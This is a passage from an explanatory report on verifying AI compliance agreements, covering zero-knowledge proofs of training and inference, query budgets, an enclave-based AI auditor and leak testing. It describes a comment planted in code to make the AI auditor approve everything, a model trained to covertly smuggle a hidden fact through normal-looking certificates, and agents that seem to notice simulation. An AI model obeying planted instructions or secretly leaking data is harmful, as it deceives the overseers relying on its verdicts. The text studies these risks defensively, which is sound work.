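Suppose the prover claims to know a number *x* for which 2^*x* leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The secret is 7, because 2^7 = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. Anyone could find it by trial here, but with numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to do so. The remainders repeat every 11 powers, so the prover can subtract 11 from any exponent that reaches 11. One round goes as follows:

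1. The prover picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and sends the remainder of 2^3, which is 8.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends 0 or 1.
3. If the verifier sent 0, the prover reveals the random number, 3. If it sent 1, the prover reveals the random number plus the secret, 3 + 7 = 10.
4. The verifier checks the answer. For 0, 2^3 must leave 8. For 1, 2^10 must leave the same remainder as 8 × 13, and both leave 12.

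An honest prover always passes. A prover who could answer both challenges could subtract one answer from the other to get the secret (10 − 3 = 7), so a prover who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge and fails half the time. Such a prover has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

The simulator works backwards. It tosses the coin first and gets 1, picks 10 as a random answer, and then calculates that the opening number must be 8 for the check to succeed. The record "8, 1, 10" is identical to the real one, although the simulator never used the secret. Both methods produce every valid record equally often. If a dishonest verifier chooses its challenge after seeing the opening number, the simulator guesses the challenge in advance and starts again if the guess is wrong, which takes two attempts on average.

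The real exchange is convincing only because the prover had to send 8 before seeing the coin. Practical systems usually replace the coin with a hash of the earlier messages, so the prover can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

### Turning a model's answer into a statement

To prove something about an AI system, the prover has to express the system's computation as equations. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this for inference (running a finished model). The provider first commits to the model's weights with a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece of the weights, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The provider can later show that one piece belongs under the root without revealing the others.

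A language model processes text in successive layers, and NanoZK proves each layer separately. The proof for a layer shows that the provider knows weights matching the published root, and that applying them to the layer's committed input gives its committed output. Each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment, so the proofs form a chain from the question to the answer. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations. More complicated functions would need too many equations, so NanoZK looks up their values in tables of 65,536 entries. This approximation changed a standard measure of the models' accuracy by less than one part in 10,000.

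The verifier learns that a model matching the published root turned this question into this answer, but does not see the weights or the values passed between layers. The provider still reads the question, as with any online chatbot.

### Proving a training run

Training involves far more computation than producing a single answer, and the prover must also show that it updated the weights correctly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a design for proofs of training for the largest models.

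Before training, the laboratory publishes one hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a private specification of the training procedure. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the laboratory proves that it carried out one training step on them as specified. During the run, the laboratory publishes commitments to intermediate values at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. Once the record is final, the auditor reveals which steps and values it will challenge. The laboratory reruns those steps and, on its own machines, passes the values to a public checking program that produces the proof.

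Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 4 and −1 to get 2 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 5. The program checks that 2 and 3 belong to the committed input, that 4 and −1 belong to the committed weights, that 5 belongs to the committed output, and that the sum is right. If the laboratory sent the 5 to another server, the program also checks that it appears in the traffic the tap hashed. The auditor receives the commitments and a pass, but none of the five numbers.

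A real layer has millions of such outputs, so the auditor samples them. If 1% are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 contains none of the wrong ones is about 1 in 10^20.

The design can enforce a compute threshold directly. The laboratory commits in advance to a maximum number of operations, and each proof adds the operations in a step to a running total and checks that the total is within the limit. In the published version this total is public, so the verifier would get the exact figure. The laboratory could instead keep the total private and prove only that the total is within the limit, which would reduce the output to a yes or no.

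Nobody has built the system. The riskiest gap is the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet proved this step for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to start with a model of just one million parameters. They say that a fundamental obstacle to proving the backward pass would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs that span several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Frontier developers increasingly rely on all three.

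As with traffic records, random sampling can miss a rare violation. If one step among 100,000 is false, 1,000 random challenges have a 1% chance of finding it. Missing a single false step matters little for a compute threshold, because a laboratory would have to run many extra steps to exceed it by much.

### What proofs cost

The table combines figures from the two designs above with some of the reported overheads collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The systems used different hardware and text lengths, so the figures show only rough magnitudes.

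| System | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ZKML (2024)** | One pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | About an hour | About 8 KB |
| **zkLLM (2024)** | One pass through a model with 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | Under 200 KB |
| **VeriLoRA (2026)** | One fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | Not given |
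| **NanoZK (2026)** | One layer of a model a sixth as wide as GPT-2 | 94 seconds, on an ordinary processor | About 6 KB |
| **Attestable (by November 2026)** | Text from Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MB |
| **Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design (2026)** | One full training step of a model with 405 billion parameters | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs (estimate) | About 200 KB (estimate) |

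The 2024 figures are out of date. Per token, Attestable is about 20 times faster than zkLLM on a model more than twice as large, although it ran on a newer chip and its proofs are much bigger. NanoZK's strength is its small proofs. Wang projects that proving a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 would take about two minutes on 12 GPUs, but has measured complete layers only at smaller widths.

Proofs take a lot of computation partly because they use exact arithmetic on numbers up to 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for rounded numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters required about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fit on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

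In 2025 Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to add only 2% to 10%, mainly because it proves only a sample of the calculations. Most of that increase comes from making training exactly repeatable, which slowed a model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6% to 8.2% in their tests. They estimate that a full-step proof would cost about $14,000 and a realistic mix of challenges about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training run. They think a working prototype would take about three years.

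### What the verifier still sees

The simulator receives the public statement, so zero knowledge does not protect anything the statement contains. The simulator also reproduces only the messages, so the definition doesn't cover how long the prover took to send them or how much power it used, and a verifier can learn from both even when the proof is perfect.

| What is visible | What it can reveal |
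|---|---|
| **The statement** | The limit the laboratory set for its run, and any other claim it makes about the training method |
| **Public inputs** | The model's answer, sometimes the question, and any running total |
| **Commitments** | Whether two sites use the same model, if both publish the same root |
| **Number of proofs** | How many layers the model has, or how many runs the laboratory declared |
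| **Proof size** | In some systems, the dimensions of the model |
| **Timing** | The size of the model, and how much computing power the laboratory can spare for proofs |
| **Requests and results** | Which site the verifier is interested in, and whether it passed |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list six items as public: the length of training, the commitments, the tags from the network taps, the proof sizes, the sampled positions and the result. They accept that an auditor could also infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, but point out that regulators already receive this information. A rival government normally doesn't, so a disclosure specification between states would have to explicitly permit these inferences or require the laboratory to disguise the information.

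NanoZK removes one of these clues by keeping each partial proof at about 3.5 KB whatever the model's width, whereas proofs from an older system, EZKL, grew to more than 14 MB. But NanoZK produces separate proofs for each layer, so the verifier can still count them to find the number of layers. The verifier can also estimate the width from the time needed to check the attention part of a layer, which rises from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds as the width grows from 16 to 256. Wang leaves side channels out of scope.

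The parties could hide most of these differences by fixing the number of proofs, their size and the time of the reply, but every laboratory would then have to spend as much on proofs as the owner of the largest permitted model. The parties could also request the same number of proofs from every site, so that outsiders cannot tell from an extra request which laboratory is under suspicion.

### Computation that nobody committed to

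Like an enclave, a proof covers only the computation it is given. A laboratory with two clusters could commit to the run on one, prove that that run stayed below the threshold, and leave out the run on the other.

Baker and colleagues therefore separate the checking of declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. For the search, the verifier must account for all the chip time in known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Zero-knowledge proofs can help check declared work and add up the declared totals. Finding hidden chips takes inspections, supply records, whistleblowers or intelligence.

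The network taps close part of the gap inside a monitored cluster. If the laboratory secretly runs more training steps than it declared, the servers exchange more data than the record accounts for, and the auditor can detect this by comparing two counts. The taps don't capture traffic inside a single server or in clusters without taps.

A laboratory could also split a forbidden run into two permitted ones. It trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, changes one weight so that the root is different, and declares the result as the starting point of a new run of the same size. Each proof shows a total below 10^26, but the model has received 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave it to future work to prove where the starting weights came from. Until then, an agreement would need another way to establish their origin, such as a rule that every run must start either from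 random weights generated by a public formula or from a declared model whose operations count toward the new run's total.

### Audits that certify the wrong thing

Even when the commitment covers everything relevant, a proof can establish less than its readers assume. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied audits in which a company proves, without revealing its model, that the model is accurate or treats groups fairly. The proof covers the model's behaviour on one set of test questions, but the public wants to know how it will behave on new questions of the same kind.

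If the company knows the audit questions before it commits to the model, it can choose training data that makes the model do well on them and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed the audit with more than 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on fresh questions, even though the company followed the agreed training procedure and the cryptography worked as designed. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

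Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some papers did not specify when the company would see the test questions, and several suggested public datasets, which any company could study in advance.

The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh questions at random, and to prove its score only after that. If the rule allows an error rate of 5%, the auditor can draw 10,000 questions and pass any model with a measured error of up to 7%. A model that meets the rule will then fail less than once in a thousand audits, and a model with a true error above 9% will pass less than once in a thousand. Each audit needs new questions because the auditor can't safely reuse ones the company has seen.

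This order does not help when the claim depends on training data that the company chooses, as in a proof that training protected the privacy of the people in the data. The auditor would need independent evidence of where the data came from, such as each person's digital signature on their own record.

This problem affects the compute threshold less because the threshold concerns a particular run and does not require a prediction about future behaviour. The problem would matter if the agreement also required safety tests on declared models, since a laboratory that knew the test questions could prove that a dangerous model had achieved an excellent score.

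### Claims that depend on an outside source

All of these proofs concern calculations that a computer can carry out entirely. Some compliance claims also depend on a person's judgement or a physical measurement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can verify every claim of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the verifier has much more time than the original check took.

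One of their examples is a company that says its secret molecule has passed a set of laboratory tests. A possible partner can ask the laboratory to repeat them, but would have to tell it the molecule's structure. Suppose a dishonest company invents the results for a molecule that failed, then sends exactly the messages an honest company would send. A partner that never asks the laboratory about this molecule can't tell the two companies apart, so it must accept both or reject both. To catch the dishonest company, the partner has to ask the laboratory, which requires knowing the structure.

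The proof treats test results as random, so that nobody can predict one without asking. It may not apply to checks with more structure. Debate, in which a second AI system argues the opposite case, does not help. If both systems know the secret, either can pass it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other system together are in the same position as the partner.

Chiesa and colleagues also found that having the outside source sign its answers gets around the problem. The laboratory tests the molecule and digitally signs the structure and results together. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule with signed results that meet the claim. The partner checks the proof without contacting the laboratory or learning the structure. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its signing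 key.

An AI agreement could use signatures in a similar way. A power meter that both governments accept could sign its readings, and the operator could prove, without releasing the readings, that they fit the workload it had committed to. For a ban on certain kinds of research, a panel of experts could read a laboratory's code and sign a finding. The laboratory would then prove that the finding refers to the code it had committed to. The rival government would never see the code, but both governments would have to trust the panel to judge the code correctly and keep it secret.

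| Claim | Can a proof establish it? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| **A declared run stayed below the threshold** | Yes, once the training design works | Evidence that the record is true, and the origin of the starting weights |
| **A declared model produced a given answer** | Yes, already for models with 31 billion parameters | The model's published commitment |
| **A model reached a certain score** | Yes | Fresh questions, chosen after the commitment |
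| **No undeclared run took place anywhere** | No | A full account of known chips, and a search for hidden ones |
| **A training method is new and therefore forbidden** | Only with a signed finding | Experts whom both sides trust |
| **A query was meant to support a cyberattack** | Only with a signed finding | A person or system to judge intent |

The parties can sometimes rewrite a rule that depends on judgement so that compliance can be proved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest, for example, that a laboratory could prove that a public classifier flagged less than an agreed share of its training data. The proof would show what the classifier decided, including its mistakes, and a laboratory could evade a public classifier more easily than a secret one.

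## How much repeated questions reveal, and how to test it

Proofs, enclaves and classifiers can each limit an answer to a word or two. A verifier that is allowed to keep asking questions can still learn a great deal, because it can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. To decide how many questions to allow, the two governments need a way to measure how much the answers reveal in total.

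### Measuring a leak in bits

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. A secret with 1,024 equally likely values contains 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Entropy extends this count to secrets whose values are not equally likely. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy when an observer sees the channel's output:

I(*S*; *O*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *O*),

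where H(*S*) is the entropy of the secret *S* beforehand and H(*S* | *O*) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the output *O*.

An average can conceal a rare disaster. Suppose a faulty channel reveals a 128-bit encryption key in one case out of a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing. Its mutual information is only 1.28 bits, yet the verifier has a 1% chance of getting the whole key. Min-entropy leakage is a better measure of that danger, because it compares the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt before and after seeing the output:

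leakage = log₂ (chance after ÷ chance before).

For the faulty channel, the chance rises from 1 in 2^128 to about 1 in 100, which is a leak of 121 bits.

The two measures agree in simpler cases. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) considers a *k*-bit secret whose values are all equally likely, and an observer who collects yes-or-no answers. Answers that settle *r* of the bits raise the chance of a correct first guess from 2^−*k* to 2^(−*k*+*r*), so both measures give *r*. If the observer can also test *n* complete guesses before giving a final one, the chance of success is multiplied by *n* + 1, up to a maximum of 1. For example, answers that settle 7 bits of a 10-bit secret leave eight candidates, and an observer who can test three of them before the final guess has a 50% chance of identifying the secret.

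A disclosure specification permits some narrowing of the candidates, so the parties also need to measure how far a channel exceeds it. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) does this for language models that may disclose a personal detail only at a certain level of precision. Its scale is based on the logarithm of the number of remaining candidates and runs from 0, when nothing has been disclosed, to 1, when the exact value has. An output that narrows 1,024 candidates to 256 scores 0.2, and one that narrows them to 32 scores 0.5. If the specification allows 0.2 and the channel's output scores 0.5, the excess is 0.3.

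### A threshold the verifier can move

A yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold reveals at most one bit about a given quarter, and asking it again reveals nothing more. If the verifier can change the threshold, it can find the exact figure. Suppose a site's total for the quarter is 6.20 × 10^25 operations, and the verifier knows only that it is one of 1,024 equally likely values from 0 to 10.23 × 10^25, in steps of 10^23. Each time, the verifier asks whether the total is at least a certain size, chosen to split the remaining values in half.

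| Question | Is the total at least … (× 10^25)? | Answer | Values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5.12 | Yes | 512 |
| **2** | 7.68 | No | 256 |
| **3** | 6.40 | No | 128 |
| **4** | 5.76 | Yes | 64 |
| **5** | 6.08 | Yes | 32 |
| **6** | 6.24 | No | 16 |
| **7** | 6.16 | Yes | 8 |
| **8** | 6.20 | Yes | 4 |
| **9** | 6.22 | No | 2 |
| **10** | 6.21 | No | 1 |

Ten permitted answers have revealed the exact figure through a channel meant to give a single verdict. The parties can prevent most of this disclosure by making the verifier list its thresholds before it sees any answers. Ten thresholds fixed in advance divide the range into 11 bands of about 93 values each, so the answers reveal at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5.

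Real compliance questions usually reveal much less than the maximum, because both sides can predict the answer. If a site is compliant 99% of the time, the answer to "did it comply?" carries about 0.08 bits on average, and 52 weekly answers carry about 4 bits. Someone searching for a secret picks questions with the least predictable answers, as in the table. A log in which "yes" and "no" are equally common would be a warning sign, though an innocent investigation of a doubtful site could produce the same pattern.

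### An AI auditor with a limited number of answers

A threshold is easy to fix, but some agreements need more varied questions, such as whether a laboratory's code contains a banned training method. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system for asking these without seeing the code. Rowstron works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The system has three agents. One acts for the verifier and asks the questions, one holds the inspected party's files, and the third, called the auditor, is a language model in a secure enclave that reads the files and answers. An audit works as follows:

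1. The inspected party hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. It also issues a ticket that limits the number of questions (to 40, for example) and the number of times the auditor may request files or searches for each question (to 50, for example).
2. The auditor starts up in its enclave. Both sides check its attestation against the published code.
3. The verifier's agent breaks a broad question into simple true-or-false questions, and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers.
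4. The auditor lists, searches and reads files through the inspected party's agent. If a file does not match its hash on the list, the auditor stops the audit.
5. A filter allows the auditor to return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The verifier gets no explanation.

The auditor and the inspected party's agent both keep a running hash of their conversation. Each new hash covers the previous hash, the latest request and the latest reply:

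*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, request, reply).

The first hash in this chain covers the file list and the ticket. Altering an early message would change every later hash, and both agents sign the hashes as they go, so neither side can deny what the auditor saw. The chain provides evidence for a later dispute but does not itself keep anything secret.

It also serves as the main defence against a dishonest inspected party. A laboratory could hide a comment in its code telling the auditor to ignore errors and approve everything. Rowstron accepts that nothing can reliably stop this, since the auditor has to read the files. But the laboratory must plant the comment before the audit begins, and the signed record then preserves it. The verifier can also use a question to ask whether the files contain such an instruction. These measures may deter a government less than a company that fears a lawsuit, because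 one false approval could give the government what it wanted.

### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers from 2019 to 2025, treating the code as private. The verifier's agent had a copy of each paper and five broad questions, and it turned the auditor's answers into a one-word verdict on each. Rowstron then repeated the audits, giving the agent a wrong paper chosen at random from the others. The table shows the verdict counts.

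| Broad question | With the right paper | With the wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the code do what the paper describes?** | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no |
| **Do the paper's results come from this code?** | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| **Is the code complete and tested?** | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no |
| **Is it of production or prototype quality?** | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype |
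| **Is its cryptography correct?** | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable |

The system rejected every wrong paper. Rowstron also checked the five unfavourable verdicts on the first two questions with the right paper, and they seemed correct. The other three questions concern only the code, so their answers should have stayed the same between the two runs, but 18 of the 63 verdicts changed. Rowstron found that most of the 18 were borderline cases.

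As a further check, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the code and asked it the same questions. Its answers differed from the auditor's on 11 of the 105 verdicts, all on the last three questions. In one case the auditor had judged a project complete, but the coding tool found that its source files were empty skeletons. Both systems used the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which weakens the check because they may make the same mistakes.

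The 21 audits took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 questions each. Seven needed more than 40 questions, so they would not have finished in a single session with the example budget. An inspected party that sets a tight question budget to protect its secrets may leave the verifier without a verdict.

The test did not show that the system keeps secrets from a rival state. The computer had no suitable enclave, so Rowstron emulated one. The auditor's model ran on Google's servers, so Google received whatever the auditor read. A Chinese laboratory could hardly agree to an audit that sent its code to an American company, even if very few bits reached the American government. Rowstron calls the use of Google's servers a significant compromise and expects frontier models to run inside enclaves soon. Smaller models already can, but they reason less well.

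The system also audited its own code. An early draft of the paper described a limit on the verifier's questions, and the auditor correctly reported that the code had no such limit. In a later audit, it found that someone had tried to extract information from the system, but it rated the attempt low quality because the script used no standard attack methods.

### What a query budget guarantees

The limit on questions matters because even a true-or-false channel can eventually transmit anything. A verifier could ask "is the first bit of the secret key 1?", then ask about the second bit, and so on to the end. Rowstron therefore bounds the leakage by the number of questions, *K*, and the number of permitted answers, *A*. Forty answers with four possible values can form 4^40 different sequences, and the logarithm of that number gives the bound in bits:

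leakage ≤ *K* × log₂ *A* = 40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

The verifier cannot exceed this limit by choosing its questions cleverly. A spy with no access to the auditor could make up all 40 answers at random and draw the same conclusions from them as the verifier would. The invented answers match the real ones with probability at least 1/4^40, so the spy's chance of guessing the secret is at least 1/4^40 of the verifier's. Forty answers can therefore multiply the chance of guessing the secret by at most 2^80. For a random 256-bit key, the verifier's chance is still at most 1 in 2^176.

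The 80-bit limit applies to one session, so a verifier that holds a session every week can get up to 52 × 80 = 4,160 bits a year. Rowstron describes recovering a 256-bit key as infeasible under the budget, which is true of one session, but four sessions allow 320 bits. To use all 320, the verifier would have to make the auditor answer "unsure" and "error" on command. With only "true" and "false", recovering the key would take seven sessions. In Rowstron's design, the inspected party can refuse a further session, but a treaty might not give it that right. The budget should therefore apply to a whole year, or to the lifetime of the secret.

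Allied governments could also pool their answers. Three governments with 40 questions each would have 120 in total, unless a single budget covers the group. Online services have the same problem with customers who open several accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proposes a protocol for AI services that answer from a private collection of documents. The provider publishes commitments and a zero-knowledge proof for each query, along with an estimate of how many accounts may be working together. Outsiders can then check a limit on what the accounts could jointly learn, without seeing the documents.

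Some bits are worth much more than others, so a cap on their number may not protect the most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues warned that a cap low enough to protect a model's weights may still let an algorithm leak. A year's 4,160 bits make 520 characters of plain text, which is enough to describe a new training technique. A single bit may be worth more than all the rest if it reveals whether a hall is used for navy work. The parties could set a separate budget for each category of secret and allow few or no questions about the most valuable ones.

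They could also agree on the questions in advance. Rowstron notes that it would be easy to give the inspected party the right to approve each question before the auditor sees it. The inspected party could then block a direct question about a key, but a refusal could itself leak information, because it suggests that the question concerned something sensitive. A list that both sides approve before the first audit avoids this, but gives the verifier less freedom to follow up on a surprising answer.

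### Harmless answers that add up

Two answers can each be harmless and still reveal a secret together. Suppose a site has two halls, and each is equally likely to do civilian or military work. An observer could ask "do both halls do the same kind of work?" and "does the second hall do military work?" Neither answer alone reveals anything about the first hall, but both together reveal what it does. *Verification with Transfer* finds that how much such questions reveal depends on how many independent facts about the secret their answers establish together. It also finds that an observer who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers does no better than one with the best fixed list. With movable thresholds, however, choosing questions this way makes a large difference.

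Totals have the same weakness. If an operator reports that halls A and B together used 70 units of computing, B and C used 90, and A and C used 60, algebra gives 20 for A, 50 for B and 40 for C. Statisticians call this a reconstruction attack, and it becomes more powerful with more overlapping totals. Rounding the totals makes the attack harder, but enough rounded totals can still reveal the original figures.

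Totals that overlap in time can reveal a schedule. If a program reports a site's exact total for the past 13 weeks every week, the difference between two consecutive reports is the newest week's figure minus that of the week that dropped out. If the site is new, its first reports cover only a few weeks of work, and the verifier can use them to calculate every week's figure. Daley warns that even a sequence of aggregate attestations may show the cadence of a laboratory's experiments. Reports on separate quarters would prevent the subtraction, and a yes-or-no answer would hide most of the variation.

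Differential privacy offers a systematic way to limit such combinations. The program adds random noise to each answer, so that no single record makes much difference to it. For a log of computing jobs, the guarantee is that for every possible output,

Pr[output with the job] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output without the job],

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a job changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105.

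Under the composition rule, if each answer can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε, then *k* answers can shift them by a factor of e^(*k*ε). Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 can shift them by e^5, or about 148, which is little protection. A tighter calculation for long series allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, while the tighter method gives about 1.8 if a one-in-a-million chance of failure is allowed. Either way, the parties can set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when they reach it.

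Differential privacy suits a compute threshold fairly well because the noise can hide small jobs without hiding a large run. To protect a job of 10^22 operations at ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of 10^22 / 0.1 = 10^23, which is a thousandth of a 10^26 threshold. Protecting a job of 10^25 operations would take noise as large as the threshold, which would make the check useless. The method could therefore conceal a laboratory's everyday experiments but not its biggest projects, which are often the ones it most wants to hide. The program also has to store each noisy answer and repeat it if the verifier asks the same question again. If it drew fresh noise every time, a verifier could ask 100 times and average the answers to remove nine-tenths of the noise.

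### Delays and doctored tests

Even if the wording of an answer is limited, its timing can reveal information. In Rowstron's audit of the system's own code, the auditor took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer each of six simple questions. The fastest answer needed two requests for files and the slowest needed 13, so the delay roughly indicated how much the auditor had to read. If the verifier can distinguish eight lengths of delay, each answer reveals up to three extra bits.

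Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours, compared with less than an hour and a half for the longest real audit. For now, random network delays partly hide differences in response time, but a verifier that can ask similar questions many times can average the delays out. The verifier also receives an encrypted log of the auditor's reasoning that only the inspected party can open. The log's length could reveal how much the auditor wrote, unless the software pads every log to the same size.

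A verifier that supplies the test may also hide a question in it. Country X, for example, could train its classifier to flag a particular submarine. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model in an enclave reads someone's private records and issues a certificate about them, such as that the person is an expert on coffee machines. Whoever chooses the model could train it to vary its answers slightly depending on another fact in the records, such as an embarrassing purchase. The model's owner could then learn that fact from certificates that look normal to everyone else.

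Breckenridge and colleagues found in experiments that requiring answers to have a valid form limited how much information a model could smuggle out and substantially weakened attacks that would have worked with fewer restrictions. They expect certificates with richer content to be more vulnerable. The table shows how quickly the limit rises in an audit of 40 questions.

| What the verifier can observe | Bits per question | Bits per session | Bits per year, with weekly sessions |
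|---|---|---|---|
| **True or false** | 1 | 40 | 2,080 |
| **Rowstron's four answers** | 2 | 80 | 4,160 |
| **Four answers and eight distinguishable delays** | 5 | 200 | 10,400 |
| **A score from 0 to 100** | 6.7 | 266 | About 13,850 |

Free text would reveal much more. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. A guesser choosing between two options was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All seven main models leaked information about the word. A stronger instruction to avoid anything related to the word reduced the leak but didn't remove it, partly because the avoidance became a clue. Short jokes leaked almost nothing. An AI inspector that wrote a paragraph to justify each verdict could therefore reveal secrets that neither it nor its operator meant to disclose.

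An article in Lawfare argues for using software instead of human inspectors because all parties can examine the software's code down to the byte. This argument is much weaker when the test contains a language model, since nobody can read billions of weights and find a hidden rule. Even if a neutral body supplies the model, the parties should permit only a few answers.

### How to test for leaks

Calculated limits apply only to the outputs that the designers thought of. To find the others, engineers can plant a secret of their own and see whether a red team, a group paid to attack the system, can recover it. A test for the reference case might work like this:

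1. The engineers write two versions of a site's records that differ only in the secret, such as whether one hall does military work. They pick a version at random for each trial.
2. One red team gets everything the channel would give the verifier, and may use its whole query budget. It can change its approach after every answer.
3. A second team gets only public information about the site.
4. Both teams guess which version the engineers picked. The difference between their success rates measures the leak.

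The second team matters because some secrets are easy to guess without access. If a team with no access is right 90% of the time, a team with access that scores 91% has learned little from the channel. The engineers also need enough trials to measure the difference precisely. Suppose each team makes 200 guesses, and the team with access gets 120 right while the other gets 100. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 19.7 points, so the true leak could be negligible or severe. Narrowing the margin to 3 points either way would take about 2,100 trials per team, which is practical only if software does most of the guessing.

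The result also depends on how the engineers count leaks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses both the share of secret items that leak and the share of runs in which at least one item leaks. If 100 runs contain ten secrets each, and 20 of the runs leak one secret each, the first rate is 2% and the second is 20%. The second is more relevant when any disclosure would badly harm the inspected party.

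Red teams have to adapt their queries to earlier answers, because real adversaries do. The experiments in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* did not include such attackers. The paper covers them with a theorem, but a channel without such a theorem would need to be tested against them. Results for one AI model are also weak evidence about another. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), researchers showed ten models evidence that they were running in a genuine enclave. Seven of the models disclosed more than when they were merely told this, and three disclosed less. A laboratory that used an AI agent to deal with inspectors would have to retest the agent whenever it changed the model.

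Leak tests can be unreliable. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether three AI agents handled private data properly during ordinary tasks, and none did in every scenario (Singapore AISI, 2026). Reviewers also found that some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation, that the software playing the users sometimes swapped roles with the agent, and that the automated judge misread some results. A leak test that uses simulated inspectors and automated scoring therefore needs people to check a sample of the transcripts.

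Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that shows how to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it does not establish filterability for a whole monitoring regime that faces a hostile state. For tests within such a regime, Daley recommends that the parties agree on the threat model beforehand, disclose who pays, have independent groups repeat the work and publish confidence intervals. A cleared or jointly trusted panel could run the most sensitive tests, keeping its methods secret but releasing its conclusions and their uncertainty.

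### Why finding no leak is not a certificate

If a red team runs 300 sessions and recovers nothing, the leak rate could still be as high as about 1% per session, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a verifier holding weekly sessions would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one leak within a year. Even this estimate assumes that the real verifier attacks the same way the red team did. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a leakage benchmark or red-team report shows only that a system resisted a specified attack under the conditions of the test.

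Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited search can miss. They trained language models on planted secrets and drew up 4,096 prompts for each secret, few enough to try them all. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who tried only 256 of those prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those cases.

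Some secrets leak in response to only a few prompts. A random search of 256 prompts covers one in 16 of the possible prompts, so it has a 94% chance of missing a leak that only one prompt can trigger. If ten prompts can trigger the leak, the search misses all of them about half the time, and if 45 can, about 5% of the time. A hostile verifier would look for the rare prompts that a random search is likely to miss.

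The parties also cannot expect a mathematical shortcut. Anyone who finds a leaking prompt can prove it by running the model once. But Feng and Stiller show that proving the absence of leaks is co-NP-complete in general, even for models that involve no randomness, and there is no known efficient method for problems of this kind. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, some leak-free systems have no short proof that others could check quickly. Feng and Stiller found an efficient method for restricted models that process only short stretches of text and then combine them in a single step. Adding a second combining step made the problem hard again, and practical language models have dozens of them.

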